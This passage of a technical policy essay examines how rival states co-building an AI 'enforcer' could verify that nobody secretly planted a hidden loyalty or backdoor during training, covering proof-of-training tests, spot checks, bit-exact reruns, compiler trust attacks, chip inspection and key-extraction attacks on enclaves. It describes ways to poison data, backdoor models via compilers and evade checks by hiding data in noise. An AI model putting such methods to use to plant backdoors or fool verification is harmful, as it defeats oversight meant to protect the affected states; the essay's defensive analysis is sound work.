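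Most of the work on such tests began with the harder problem of how governments could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a training transcript, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and has to show that the training it describes would have produced the snapshots. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

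Shavit's scheme requires knowing about every large training run anywhere, whereas the builders of an enforcer need the history of only one file. Disloyal copies that North trains in secret don't affect the enforcer unless their weights get into the agreed machines. But Shavit's scheme does not cover small-scale training, and the extra round of fine-tuning that the builders fear is very small, so they can't borrow his method of looking for large amounts of computing.

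A related idea could help at the data centre where the run takes place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing, fingerprinting and timestamping all traffic in and out. If the operator can later show that the declared work accounts for that traffic, inspectors have reason to believe the machines did nothing else.

### What a model has just read

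Choi and colleagues turned the transcript into something an inspector could test cheaply. They call the problem "proof of training data": a developer has to convince an inspector that certain data, and no other, produced a given set of weights. Their main test relies on a model briefly over-fitting to text it has just seen, meaning that it predicts that text better than similar text it has never seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure

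M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

M is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on a document d, so if those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, M is 0.2. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the document, then slowly faded. An inspector can therefore sample a few documents from each stretch of the declared data and check whether M peaks where the transcript implies.

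The researchers ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in the larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. The tests exposed transcripts spliced together from two runs, because the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. They also exposed fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones, even though the loss curve looked smooth, and detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data in a stretch of training. When run on 1 per cent of the data, the tests took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training.

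The over-fitting test did much worse at detecting undeclared data, which is what South would fear most. When the researchers added such data to one stretch of training, the test found nothing, because an inspector can't test for documents nobody has mentioned. The researchers could still detect the additions from an unusually large change in the weights, and from getting a different result when they retrained that stretch. But even the smallest addition was 5 per cent of a stretch, or about 25 million tokens, which is roughly sixty times the total length of the 250 documents that were enough for Souly's team to plant a backdoor.

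Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors and would miss very small changes to the weights. For an enforcer, it is therefore useful for checking that the declared training took place, but poor at revealing any other training. The method also requires the developer to hand over its data, weights and code. A company would strongly object to that, but it matters less here because joint builders would mostly be sharing these anyway.

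### Whether another history would fit

A good transcript has to be faithful, meaning that the declared training really produces the declared checkpoints. It also has to be unique, meaning that North couldn't find another dataset that would also produce the same weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies both requirements to declared computing jobs in general and lists constraints that might rule out forgeries, such as a verifiably random data order.

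Choi and colleagues argue informally that a certified random start makes a second training history very hard to find. The argument wouldn't work for the simplest models, such as a linear model, which ends up with almost the same weights from any start, so its final weights don't show where it began. In most neural networks, though, the units in a layer can swap places without affecting what the network does. A layer with b units has b! such arrangements (b! is b × (b − 1) × … × 1, more than three million for ten units). Training from a rearranged start leads to final weights rearranged in the same way. There should therefore be a vast number of equally good sets of final weights, and a random start is very unlikely to lead to one picked in advance. The argument assumes that these sets lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues admit is sometimes false.

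Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They write that it may be impossible to know that a transcript is the only one that could feasibly have produced a given set of weights, and that it is unclear how well the methods would stand up to an adversary. They give such a proof a rating of medium feasibility, with one to three years of development, and a provably random start a rating of high feasibility, with less than a year.

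That doubt would matter a great deal if South had to reconstruct the enforcer's history from a transcript North handed over afterwards, but it matters less for a witnessed run. South helped draw the seed before training began and has kept its own copy of the log ever since, so North can't produce a different history later. South's remaining problem is faithfulness, and newer work has made more progress on that.

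### Spot checks on every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that logs fingerprints of the data and of the model's state before and after every update, then repeats a few random updates and compares the results. It draws the random number that decides whether to repeat an update only after logging that update, so a cheater can't tamper only with updates they know will go unchecked.

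Because fingerprinting all the weights at every step would be slow, Liu and Sharma multiply each block of weights by a fixed matrix and fingerprint the much smaller block that results. They prove that any alteration that leaves the smaller block unchanged must change more than a few weights. They also tested the method by training a model of 100 million weights to change its behaviour while keeping the smaller block the same, and the check caught every attempt they report. On a model with two billion weights, the system made training at most 19 per cent slower.

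With 1 per cent of steps checked, they caught undeclared data almost every time, at any amount they considered meaningful poisoning. They had spread the additions evenly over the run, however, and that makes a difference. If each step has a chance p of being checked and k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked (p = 0.01), the system would catch at least one of 459 false steps 99 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten only about 10 per cent of the time. The builders should therefore check much more often where a few false steps could do the most harm. Fine-tuning on verdicts might take only a few thousand steps, so they could repeat every one. Honest repetitions on different chips can give slightly different numbers, so *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients (the slopes that determine each update)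 and allows for ordinary drift.

The faster version of Liu and Sharma's system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or extract its recorder, a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. That assumption may be reasonable for the system's purpose, a public leaderboard for research models, but rivals should not accept it, because a national intelligence service would probably be able to forge or extract the program. Each builder would want its own recorder on machines it trusts.

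Cryptography might eventually replace the spot checks. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some systems prove that every update used the committed data and weights, and can combine those proofs into one certificate for a whole run. Such a certificate would rule out a concealed stage between the committed start and the committed finish. The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a model with five trillion weights could take nearly six days. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, particularly when it changes only a small add-on to the model, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is about proofs of that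 kind.

The builders should check what any "proof of training" proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a claimed score on certain test text. That takes much less computation than proving the training itself, because the computation need not grow with the number of training steps, but a model with a concealed stage could pass as easily as one without.

A proof that keeps the training data secret adds little for builders who already share that data. It could matter more to the other states bound by the enforcer, which would otherwise have to take both builders' word. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both without revealing them.

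### Witnessing a grader

The method of Choi and colleagues does not cover reinforcement learning. Witnesses can still log each answer as the model produces it, along with its score, and later rerun the committed grader on a random sample. This would expose a secret substitute for the agreed grader, but it wouldn't show that the agreed grader was fair.

To check whether a trained grader favours one state, the builders could adapt a test from *Alignment Tampering* (2026). The researchers generated pairs of similar answers to 1,000 prompts, one containing the word "AI" and one without it, to see which a trained grader preferred. Three graders of types designed to be robust all favoured the answers with the word, one of them in 96.8 per cent of pairs. South could run the same test using pairs of answers with the states' names swapped.

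Passing that test might not be enough. *Alignment Tampering* also reports that an unbiased grader can strengthen a bias in the model when the biased answers are better in other ways. If the enforcer's lenient rulings on northern sites were better argued than its strict ones, an unbiased grader would reward them, and the enforcer would become more lenient toward those sites. The log would show only a grader working as intended. To catch this, the builders would have to compare rulings on matched northern and southern cases throughout training, and stop if a gap opened.

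### A perfect record of a bad recipe

If the seed was random, the log is true, and the installed file is the one both sides watched being made, South knows that the agreed recipe produced the enforcer, but not that the recipe was harmless. If both sides had accepted poisoned documents, the log would prove only that the model trained on them at the agreed steps.

Training code has the same problem, but the builders can do somewhat more about it. Liu and Sharma require the update program to be short, so that whatever the model learns has to come from the logged data. That would stop North's agents from hiding a dataset inside the program, but a few lines could still give one side's examples extra weight. Each builder could also have its own programmers write the training program from a shared specification, and the two sides could then compare results over the first few hundred steps. If a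 flaw in one version affected those steps, the results would probably diverge. A flaw in the specification would appear in both versions, so the comparison would not reveal it.

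## Could each party repeat the training and get the same model?

South could rerun the whole recipe itself and check whether the same weights come out, instead of relying on watching North's machines. If the two final files have the same fingerprint, no concealed stage can have affected the result, and South would know this without trusting any machine in North's data centre. However, even two honest runs of the same recipe usually give slightly different weights. Engineers can now prevent this on small models, and one developer reports doing so on a very large one.

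### The same file from the same source

Ordinary software has a similar problem. A downloaded program is usually a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. A build server made it from readable source code, and an intruder on that server can add code that doesn't appear in the source. In a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source and the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so a user can rebuild the program and compare the result with the download. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists Debian, Tails and NixOS, three free operating systems, among the projects that have put substantial effort into this.

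Hatta wants AI training to meet the same standard. A training run has more ingredients than a software build. Besides the code and data, the result depends on the settings, the random numbers drawn, every layer of software down to the chip drivers, and the chips themselves. Hatta considers full reproducibility difficult but not impossible, and cites a team that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial. North and South have already agreed on most of the ingredients and published commitments to them, so their main difficulty would be the chips.

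### Why two honest runs differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of small units working at once. Different models of GPU split the sum differently. Even on a single GPU, some routines let each unit add its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny delays and changes from run to run. *DASH*, a 2026 paper on training hardware, reports ten repetitions of the same calculation of the slopes used in an update. The largest deviation averaged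 0.00024 in one set-up and 0.00049 in another, and it was zero when the order of addition was fixed.

Small deviations accumulate because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Two runs that differ only in effects of this size end as meaningfully different models, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). They may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases. Comparing fingerprints doesn't help then, because it shows only whether two files are identical, not how close they are.

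### The trouble with "close enough"

South could accept any result that is close to North's. Jia and colleagues took this approach in 2021 in a scheme called proof-of-learning, in which an inspector retrains a few segments of a run from saved checkpoints and checks that the results land near the checkpoints that follow. Early versions proved forgeable, as Shavit recounts. Choi and colleagues use a later measure of closeness:

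error = 2‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W is the final checkpoint North reported, Ŵ is the final checkpoint South gets by retraining, and ‖ ‖ means distance. An error of 0.01 means that the distance between North's and South's final checkpoints is 1% of the distance the weights moved during training.

North can choose any weights within whatever error limit the builders set. With five trillion weights, that leaves a great many possibilities, and some might contain a backdoor. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, describes the same weakness in checks on finished models. If auditors accept approximate matches, an operator can hide messages in the small variations, change the software without reporting it, or run extra work on the side. Statistical tests can limit how much an operator hides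 but can't eliminate it. If North cheated, it could also blame any small discrepancy on rounding.

### Getting the numbers to agree

One remedy is to calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round often, so that the unreliable last digits disappear. This mostly works, but it fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted values, because a tiny difference then decides which way the result rounds. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with three numbers, 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Their sum, rounded to a 16-bit format, is 23.390625 when they are added in one order and 23.375 when they are added in another.

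The researchers therefore have the trainer record which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those choices. They tested this on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights that they trained from scratch, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights that they fine-tuned. The trainer and auditor got identical weights with every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, but the trainer had to store at least 18 megabytes of records per step because it couldn't tell in advance which ones the auditor would need.

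Those records give North a little discretion. If it knows which chips South uses and finds n roundings that South will copy, it can choose among 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that North could not insert a backdoor of its choice this way, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full study of such manipulation to future work. Rivals would do better with a method that needs no such records.

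*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Gensyn, describes such a method. Gensyn's software makes every chip add the terms of each sum in the same order. A chip can still compute separate sums at the same time, but it can't split one sum among many units as freely, so some of its capacity stays idle. On an NVIDIA A100, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer than usual, and fine-tuning a small add-on to a model with eight billion weights took 126 per cent longer. The software ran on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs, often using numbers with fewer bits.

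Work since then has reduced both the cost and the gap in scale:

- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* puts the cost of one set of fixed-order routines at about 20 per cent of the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model.
- *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's paper, claims to keep 95 to 98 per cent of normal speed.
- *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get the same output from a finished model however many GPUs share the work.

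The largest example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines designed to give identical results every time. Each processing unit writes its contribution to its own space in memory, and a final step adds the contributions in a fixed order, rather than the units adding to one total in whatever order they finish. The company calls the slowdown minimal but gives no figure for training.

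The largest model in the Gensyn tests is about one six-hundredth of the size assumed here for an enforcer, but DeepSeek's is about a third. Size therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle when one developer repeats a run on its own machines. But DeepSeek wanted determinism for debugging and consistent post-training, and it is harder for a rival to repeat the run on different chips. South would gain most from repeating the training on chips that North had no part in making, which is the case engineers have the least evidence about. Srivastava's team and Gensyn benchmarked only NVIDIA GPUs.

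South might instead imitate North's chips in software. Cankaya built a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding that several NVIDIA GPUs make. In one test on part of a model with four billion weights, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. So far it works only for running a finished model, and training involves more routines in which the order of addition can vary. The program is also much slower than a GPU, so South could recheck samples with it but not a whole training run.

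In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. If one word of an answer differs between the two sides' runs, the rest may differ too, and the two sides are then training on different data. Developers also tend to use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train on them, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that make the probabilities match exactly. The builders would also have to check any low-level code written by AI agents. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published routines from such agents and confirmed 19 cases in which the result for one request could depend on what else the chip was processing.

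### Finding the step where two runs part

Once honest runs produce identical models, a mismatch means at least one side departed from the recipe, and each will accuse the other. A procedure called refereed delegation lets a third party settle the dispute without owning a large data centre. Canetti and colleagues devised it for ordinary programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

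Suppose the run had a million steps and each side kept 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee compares the checkpoints' fingerprints and finds the first that differs, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Both sides repeat those steps from the last checkpoint they agree on, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The referee compares again, and both sides repeat the 100 steps still in dispute, saving a checkpoint at every step. A third comparison finds the step where the runs first differ, and each side has repeated only about 1 per cent of its training.

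A small referee still can't rerun a whole training step of a large model, so the two sides break the step into operations and send fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation on which they disagree. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee does that one calculation, which in Gensyn's example needs only dozens of megabytes of memory. If North used an extra document at that step, the two sides will disagree about the inputs instead, and the referee can check those inputs against the published commitment to the data. A university in a neutral country could judge a dispute between two great powers this way, if both had agreed in advance to accept its finding.

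The method guarantees the right result if at least one of the parties that ran the training is honest. A company that hires two strangers to train a model can only hope that one of them is honest. South, by contrast, does one of the runs itself and knows whether it followed the recipe. Other states that the enforcer governs don't have that assurance, since North and South could agree to cheat in the same way and get matching results.

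The referee can show who made the error but not whether a faulty chip or a saboteur caused it. It would be simpler for both sides to train at the same time, compare fingerprints at every checkpoint, and go back to the last matching checkpoint whenever the fingerprints differ. A government could readily store a hundred checkpoints of a model with five trillion weights, which would take up about six petabytes at 32-bit precision, including the running averages that training programs commonly keep for each weight.

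### Rechecking only part of the run

A full rerun of the training at least doubles the computing bill. Choi and colleagues ruled it out for routine regulation because a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. Two rich states could probably afford to rerun the training of a single enforcer, but they might still prefer to recheck a sample of it.

They would divide the run into n segments, each beginning from a saved checkpoint. If North altered m of them and South rechecks k at random, South misses the tampering only when all k come from the n − m honest segments. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, its chance of catching at least one altered segment is

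1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If South rechecks 100 of the 1,000 segments, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching one altered segment and about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. For a 99 per cent chance, it would have to recheck about 370 segments if North had altered ten, and 990 if North had altered one.

Sampling works much better against large-scale cheating. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. That would deter someone who has to cheat a lot to gain anything, such as a company doing forbidden work on many of its chips.

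North could cheat much less and still get what it wants. If 1,000 segments share 100 trillion tokens, each has 100 billion. Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations would fill less than a thousandth of one segment, so North could do all its cheating in a single segment and face a 10 per cent chance of discovery. A company might find that risk too high, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might accept it. The builders should therefore recheck every segment if they can possibly afford it. This would take less time than a second full run, because South could recheck many segments at once, each from its own checkpoint.

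### Proofs in place of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof of training would spare South the rerun, but Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even the best techniques take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation being proved. At that rate, proving a hundred-day training run would take about 2,700 years on the same machines.

Proving times for small models vary widely. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system from 2024 that took 22 minutes to prove one update of an image model with ten million weights, using just 16 images. Their own method took six seconds for a comparable task. Liu and Sharma give a figure of just under a second for another system and a model with the same number of weights, which suggests that proving time depends heavily on the design of the model and the proof. None of these figures is therefore a reliable guide to how long the proofs would take for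 an enforcer.

Cankaya notes that proofs also require deterministic calculation, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that they often replace some of a model's functions with approximations that can make it perform worse. Their main advantage is that nobody needs a second data centre or an honest party to repeat the work. But North and South would each have a data centre, so a rerun would give them almost the same assurance with much less computation.

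### The same poison twice

An exact rerun of the training also reproduces the effects of any poisoned data. If 250 of North's documents create a backdoor in the enforcer, South's copy will have the same backdoor, and the two models' fingerprints will match.

South could rerun the fine-tuning without North's examples and compare the two models' verdicts. Because South can repeat the training exactly, it would know that rounding had not caused any difference. But the models would differ even if North were honest, because its examples are supposed to teach the enforcer something about northern sites. The comparison could also miss a loyalty that appeared only in a border crisis.

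## Could chips, compilers or data centres betray one side?

South can compare fingerprints, keep logs and rerun the training, but it does all of this on computers it probably didn't make. If North or one of its allies supplies the chips, or the software that drives them, North might be able to alter the enforcer during training or make South's checks pass when they should fail. Nobody can yet prove that a finished advanced chip is free of hidden changes. The builders can reduce this risk by running the same job on machines from different makers, because North would then have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

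### What lies under the training code

The training code that both sides have read depends on several layers that they mostly haven't.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Supply ready-made routines, such as matrix multiplication | Open-source projects and chip companies |
| Compiler | Translates code into instructions for a particular chip | Mostly the chip's designer |
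| Firmware | Starts the chip and manages it from below the operating system | The chip's designer |
| Chip design | Fixes the layout of tens of billions of transistors | A few companies, above all NVIDIA, with Huawei the main Chinese one |
| Fabrication | Turns the design into a physical chip | For the most advanced chips, mostly TSMC of Taiwan |
| Data centre | Provides power, cooling, networking and guards | The operator and the state where it stands |

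ASML, a Dutch company, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of those chips. This concentration makes chips easier for governments to track, but it also gives a few firms, and the governments with power over them, an opportunity to tamper with everyone's chips.

Scher and Thiergart write that both sides would have to trust suppliers such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel not to have introduced vulnerabilities. All but TSMC are American. In a project between the United States and China, China would therefore have more to fear from these suppliers' chips, and the United States would have the same fear if the project used Huawei's.

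### Altering the enforcer, or lying about it

The equipment could change the enforcer during training. A change deep in a chip is probably a poor way to plant a loyalty, because the circuits multiply numbers without any information about which ones concern northern data centres. Crude errors would be more likely to damage the model than to make it loyal. A compiler or library would be a better place to plant a loyalty because it handles whole programs. *ImpNet*, a 2022 paper by Clifford and colleagues, showed that a machine-learning compiler can add a backdoor that is in neither the model's training data nor its weights. Researchers have also demonstrated changes to chips that ordinary optical inspection would not reveal.

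The other danger is that the checking equipment gives false results. North could plant a loyalty by ordinary means, such as an undeclared round of fine-tuning, and use a corrupted device to report that the fingerprints match. The device would need no information about the loyalty, so this is the easier kind of hardware attack to imagine working.

The equipment used for checking can be simple and slow, however, so the builders can make it from parts that both sides can inspect. They can't do that with the chips that train the enforcer, so they need another way to find out whether those chips did what they should.

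### Clean source code, corrupted compiler

Even if both sides read the source code of every program they use, they couldn't be sure what their machines do. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984.

A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually make a new version by running its source code through the old version. Thompson described a compiler altered to insert a backdoor whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this alteration, so he added a second one, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations into the new version. He could then delete both from the source, and the altered compiler would still put them into each new version.

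North and South could agree on every line of a compiler's source, compile it in front of witnesses, and still get a program that tampers with the enforcer.

In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a reply, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that A is the compiler under suspicion, in the form a machine runs, and s is the source code it supposedly came from. Write c(s, X) for the program that results when compiler X translates s. An honest compiler should reproduce itself, so that

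c(s, A) = A

Thompson's corrupted compiler passes this test too, which is why the test isn't enough. South therefore takes an unrelated compiler, T, and translates the same source twice:

B₁ = c(s, T)

B₂ = c(s, B₁)

B₁ won't be identical to A, because T has its own way of turning source into instructions. But if A hasn't been tampered with, both are translations of s, so they should produce the same output from the same input. The input here is s itself, so B₂ should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations, B₂ will lack them and the two files will differ.

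The main assumption is that T translates s faithfully. T can have bugs or even backdoors, as long as they don't affect how it translates s. South could use a compiler it wrote itself and North could repeat the test with its own, so neither would have to trust the other's. The compiler being tested must also produce the same output from the same input, and the machines must run the test correctly. Wheeler later demonstrated the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and used it to detect a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose.

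A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so both sides still have to check the source for malicious code, which requires access to it. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source for the last stage of its compiler, which produces the instructions its chips run. The builders would have to either persuade NVIDIA to open that code to both governments or write a replacement themselves, which would be a large project.

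### Looking inside a chip

There is no equivalent of Wheeler's test for a finished chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, found no known way to image an advanced chip's transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. In theory, an inspector can photograph one layer under a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but it is unclear how well this would work. The inspector still could not be certain about any other chip, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical.

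South could still inspect a random sample of chips under a microscope, destroying them in the process. Suppose the data centre has 100,000 chips and the inspection always detects any alteration. If North had to alter 1 per cent of the chips to achieve anything, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time. If North needed to alter only one chip, the sample would include it 0.3 per cent of the time. One might be enough. Chips pool their results at every training step, so a single altered chip could affect every weight, and a single corrupted recorder could falsify a log.

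If the builders can't inspect finished chips, they might watch the factory make them. But this could reveal trade secrets that give TSMC and NVIDIA part of their lead, and the companies' home governments would also object. Harack and colleagues regard joint production of the most advanced chips as an unsolved problem.

The outlook is better for the equipment that does the checking. Inspectors can reliably image older chips with much larger features and a single layer. For a similar reason, researchers have built a prototype device for inspecting warheads around a processor from the 1970s. Rivals could also make simple chips together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think that checking devices separate from the AI chips, rather than new features on the chips themselves, might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

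Slow devices could do some of the work. A device that fingerprints 10 megabytes a second would take about twelve days to get through a ten-terabyte file of weights, and twelve of them could split the file and finish in a day. Slow devices could not keep up with the traffic between chips during training, so Harack and colleagues suggest recording only what passes in and out of groups of chips.

The builders should inspect the equipment together in the same room. If either side inspects a device alone before handing it over, the other may suspect it of altering the device. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly guarded facility where engineers from both sides can test hardware together. The builders would need this facility throughout the project, since AI chips fail often and each replacement could introduce compromised hardware.

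### What an enclave can promise

Many current processors have a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA offers a version for AI chips under the name "confidential computing". An enclave can also vouch for the software it is running, which is called remote attestation. South sends a fresh random number n. The chip fingerprints the software, and signs the result with a private key k that should never leave the chip:

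signature = Sign_k(H(software), n)

South checks the signature with the matching public key. The fresh number stops North from replaying an old answer. If the fingerprint matches the agreed training program, South has evidence that the program is running, even if the machine is in another country.

All of this depends on k remaining secret, because anyone with a copy can sign a statement that the agreed program is running when it isn't. In October 2025 an academic team published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from up-to-date Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The team could also use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip companies generally don't intend their enclaves to resist such attacks. Harack and colleagues had already noted that NVIDIA did not intend confidential computing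 on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

A company renting computers from a cloud provider may be able to tolerate that limit, since the provider would lose its customers if they caught it opening machines to steal keys. In a joint project, South has to guard against the host itself. North would own the building, could keep a machine in a laboratory for months, and would have a national intelligence service to help. An attestation from North's data centre therefore gives South very little assurance unless South also knows that nobody has opened the machine.

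The builders could get some of that knowledge from cameras and seals, and by watching the chips from the factory to the rack. They could also require each chip to answer a signed query every few seconds, so that nobody could remove it for long unnoticed. The queries are useless if someone copied the chip's key before it arrived. South also relies on the manufacturer to say which public keys belong to genuine chips, so a government that could compel the manufacturer might get it to vouch for a key that the government held.

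Enclaves would still be useful against outsiders. They might also let South test the enforcer with questions that North can't see, though South should assume that a determined host could eventually read them.

### A data centre that both sides guard

If neither side can trust machines in the other's building, the two sides could put them in a shared one. Scher and Thiergart propose a mutually trusted data centre, where inspectors would rerun samples of a country's AI work without learning its secrets. They rate its feasibility as medium, meaning that it needs some technical innovation, probably within reach of fewer than 200 experts working for a year. They estimate that it would take one to six years to design and implement, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

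Hardware is one reason for the wide range. Scher and Thiergart point out that hidden flaws in chips may not be a concern in most security work, but matter here because states can introduce them. Open-source processors offer some precedent for hardware that both sides could examine, but they are far slower than AI chips. Building mutual confidence might therefore take years of collaboration, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work still warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

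Harack and colleagues describe a similar building in more detail. It would ideally stand in a country not strongly aligned with either side, and nothing would go in or out without both sides' agreement. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would watch for tampering. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device if someone attacked the site. If so, the builders of an enforcer would want to keep copies of their checkpoints elsewhere.

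Harack and colleagues say construction of a neutral data centre could begin at once, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They knew of no civilian AI data centre in 2025 that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. They call such a neutral data centre a major crux for AI verification because several of their schemes depend on it.

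The enforcer's builders have a somewhat easier problem than the one these reports address. Much of both reports is about secrets leaking, since a country might have to bring its military models to the building. North and South would already be sharing most of their data and code, so they mainly need the data centre to compute correctly. They can test that by repeating the work elsewhere, whereas the theft of a secret may leave no trace.

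Harack and colleagues rate rules about what data centres compute as unverifiable today and verifiable after about five years of serious effort. That rating is the relevant one here because South needs to know what the data centre computed, though South would have much more access than the inspectors in their report. They rate agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, but this doesn't show that joint projects are easy to verify, because the rating covers only whether members can see if anyone is misusing the shared resources.

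### The Glass Perimeter

The Glass Perimeter, a 2026 proposal that builds on a draft by Cankaya, is based on the view that rivals will probably never agree on a chip they both trust. So each side uses its own chips, and the two sides' electronics never touch.

In the proposal, North runs a data centre and South checks it. Data enters and leaves on optical fibre. A splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, sends one copy of the light to North's computer and another to South's. South's computer fingerprints everything that leaves the building. It can send South only short signed messages, and North checks them first to confirm they contain no stolen data.

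South then picks outputs at random and asks for an audit. North delivers the model and the original input to a sealed room on the site, where South's computer repeats the calculation. The computer compares the result's fingerprint with that of the output that left the building, and reports only whether they match. A disagreement might go to a third computer, run by a neutral party.

Like the spot checks on training steps, these audits are much better at catching large-scale cheating than at catching a few false results. After 300 clean audits, South can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the outputs are false, and after 10,000, that less than 0.03 per cent are. This isn't very reassuring for an enforcer, because 0.03 per cent of a million-step training run is 300 steps, which might be enough to plant a hidden loyalty.

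Cankaya designed the scheme mainly for models already in use, where each answer has a clear input and output. Training is harder to check, because thousands of chips exchange results continually and an audit could require returning the whole data centre to the last checkpoint. One suggestion is to train on separate groups of computers that exchange results only occasionally, so South could repeat one group's share of the work. Nobody has shown this would work for an enforcer, and many parts of the proposal still need development.

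Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for recording network traffic. Two independently designed devices, neither trusted by both sides, would fingerprint the same data, perhaps along with a third device from a credible outsider. Any mismatch would alert everyone. Harack and colleagues also warn that an operator can hide information in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a number. So even if the splitter shows South every bit that leaves the building, South may not be able to tell what the bits mean.

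### The same job on different machines

The Glass Perimeter and Wheeler's test both compare the work of machines that are unlikely to share a hidden fault. North and South could check the whole enforcer this way by each running the training on their own equipment. If North's chips or compiler changed the weights, South's run would produce different ones. South could detect the tampering without knowing how it worked or which layer it was in.

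Comparing the two sets of weights can reveal a flaw only if the machines don't share it. If both sides used NVIDIA chips from the same factories, with the same firmware and compiler, a shared flaw would produce the same wrong weights on both machines. South would want chips that North had no part in making, and a compiler and libraries written by its own people. The main obstacle is still getting two such different machines to round numbers in the same way.

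South's own chips may also be slower. If they ran at a fifth of the speed of North's, South would need either 500 days or five times as many chips to repeat a 100-day training run. South should therefore begin with fine-tuning, since it could repeat that whole stage even on slow chips, and more than once with different compilers.

Comparing the results takes very little equipment, because a typical fingerprint is 64 characters long and two officials can read theirs to each other across a table. South's own device could still compute the fingerprint falsely, but South can reduce that risk by fingerprinting the file on several machines of different makes and ages, including some old enough to inspect.

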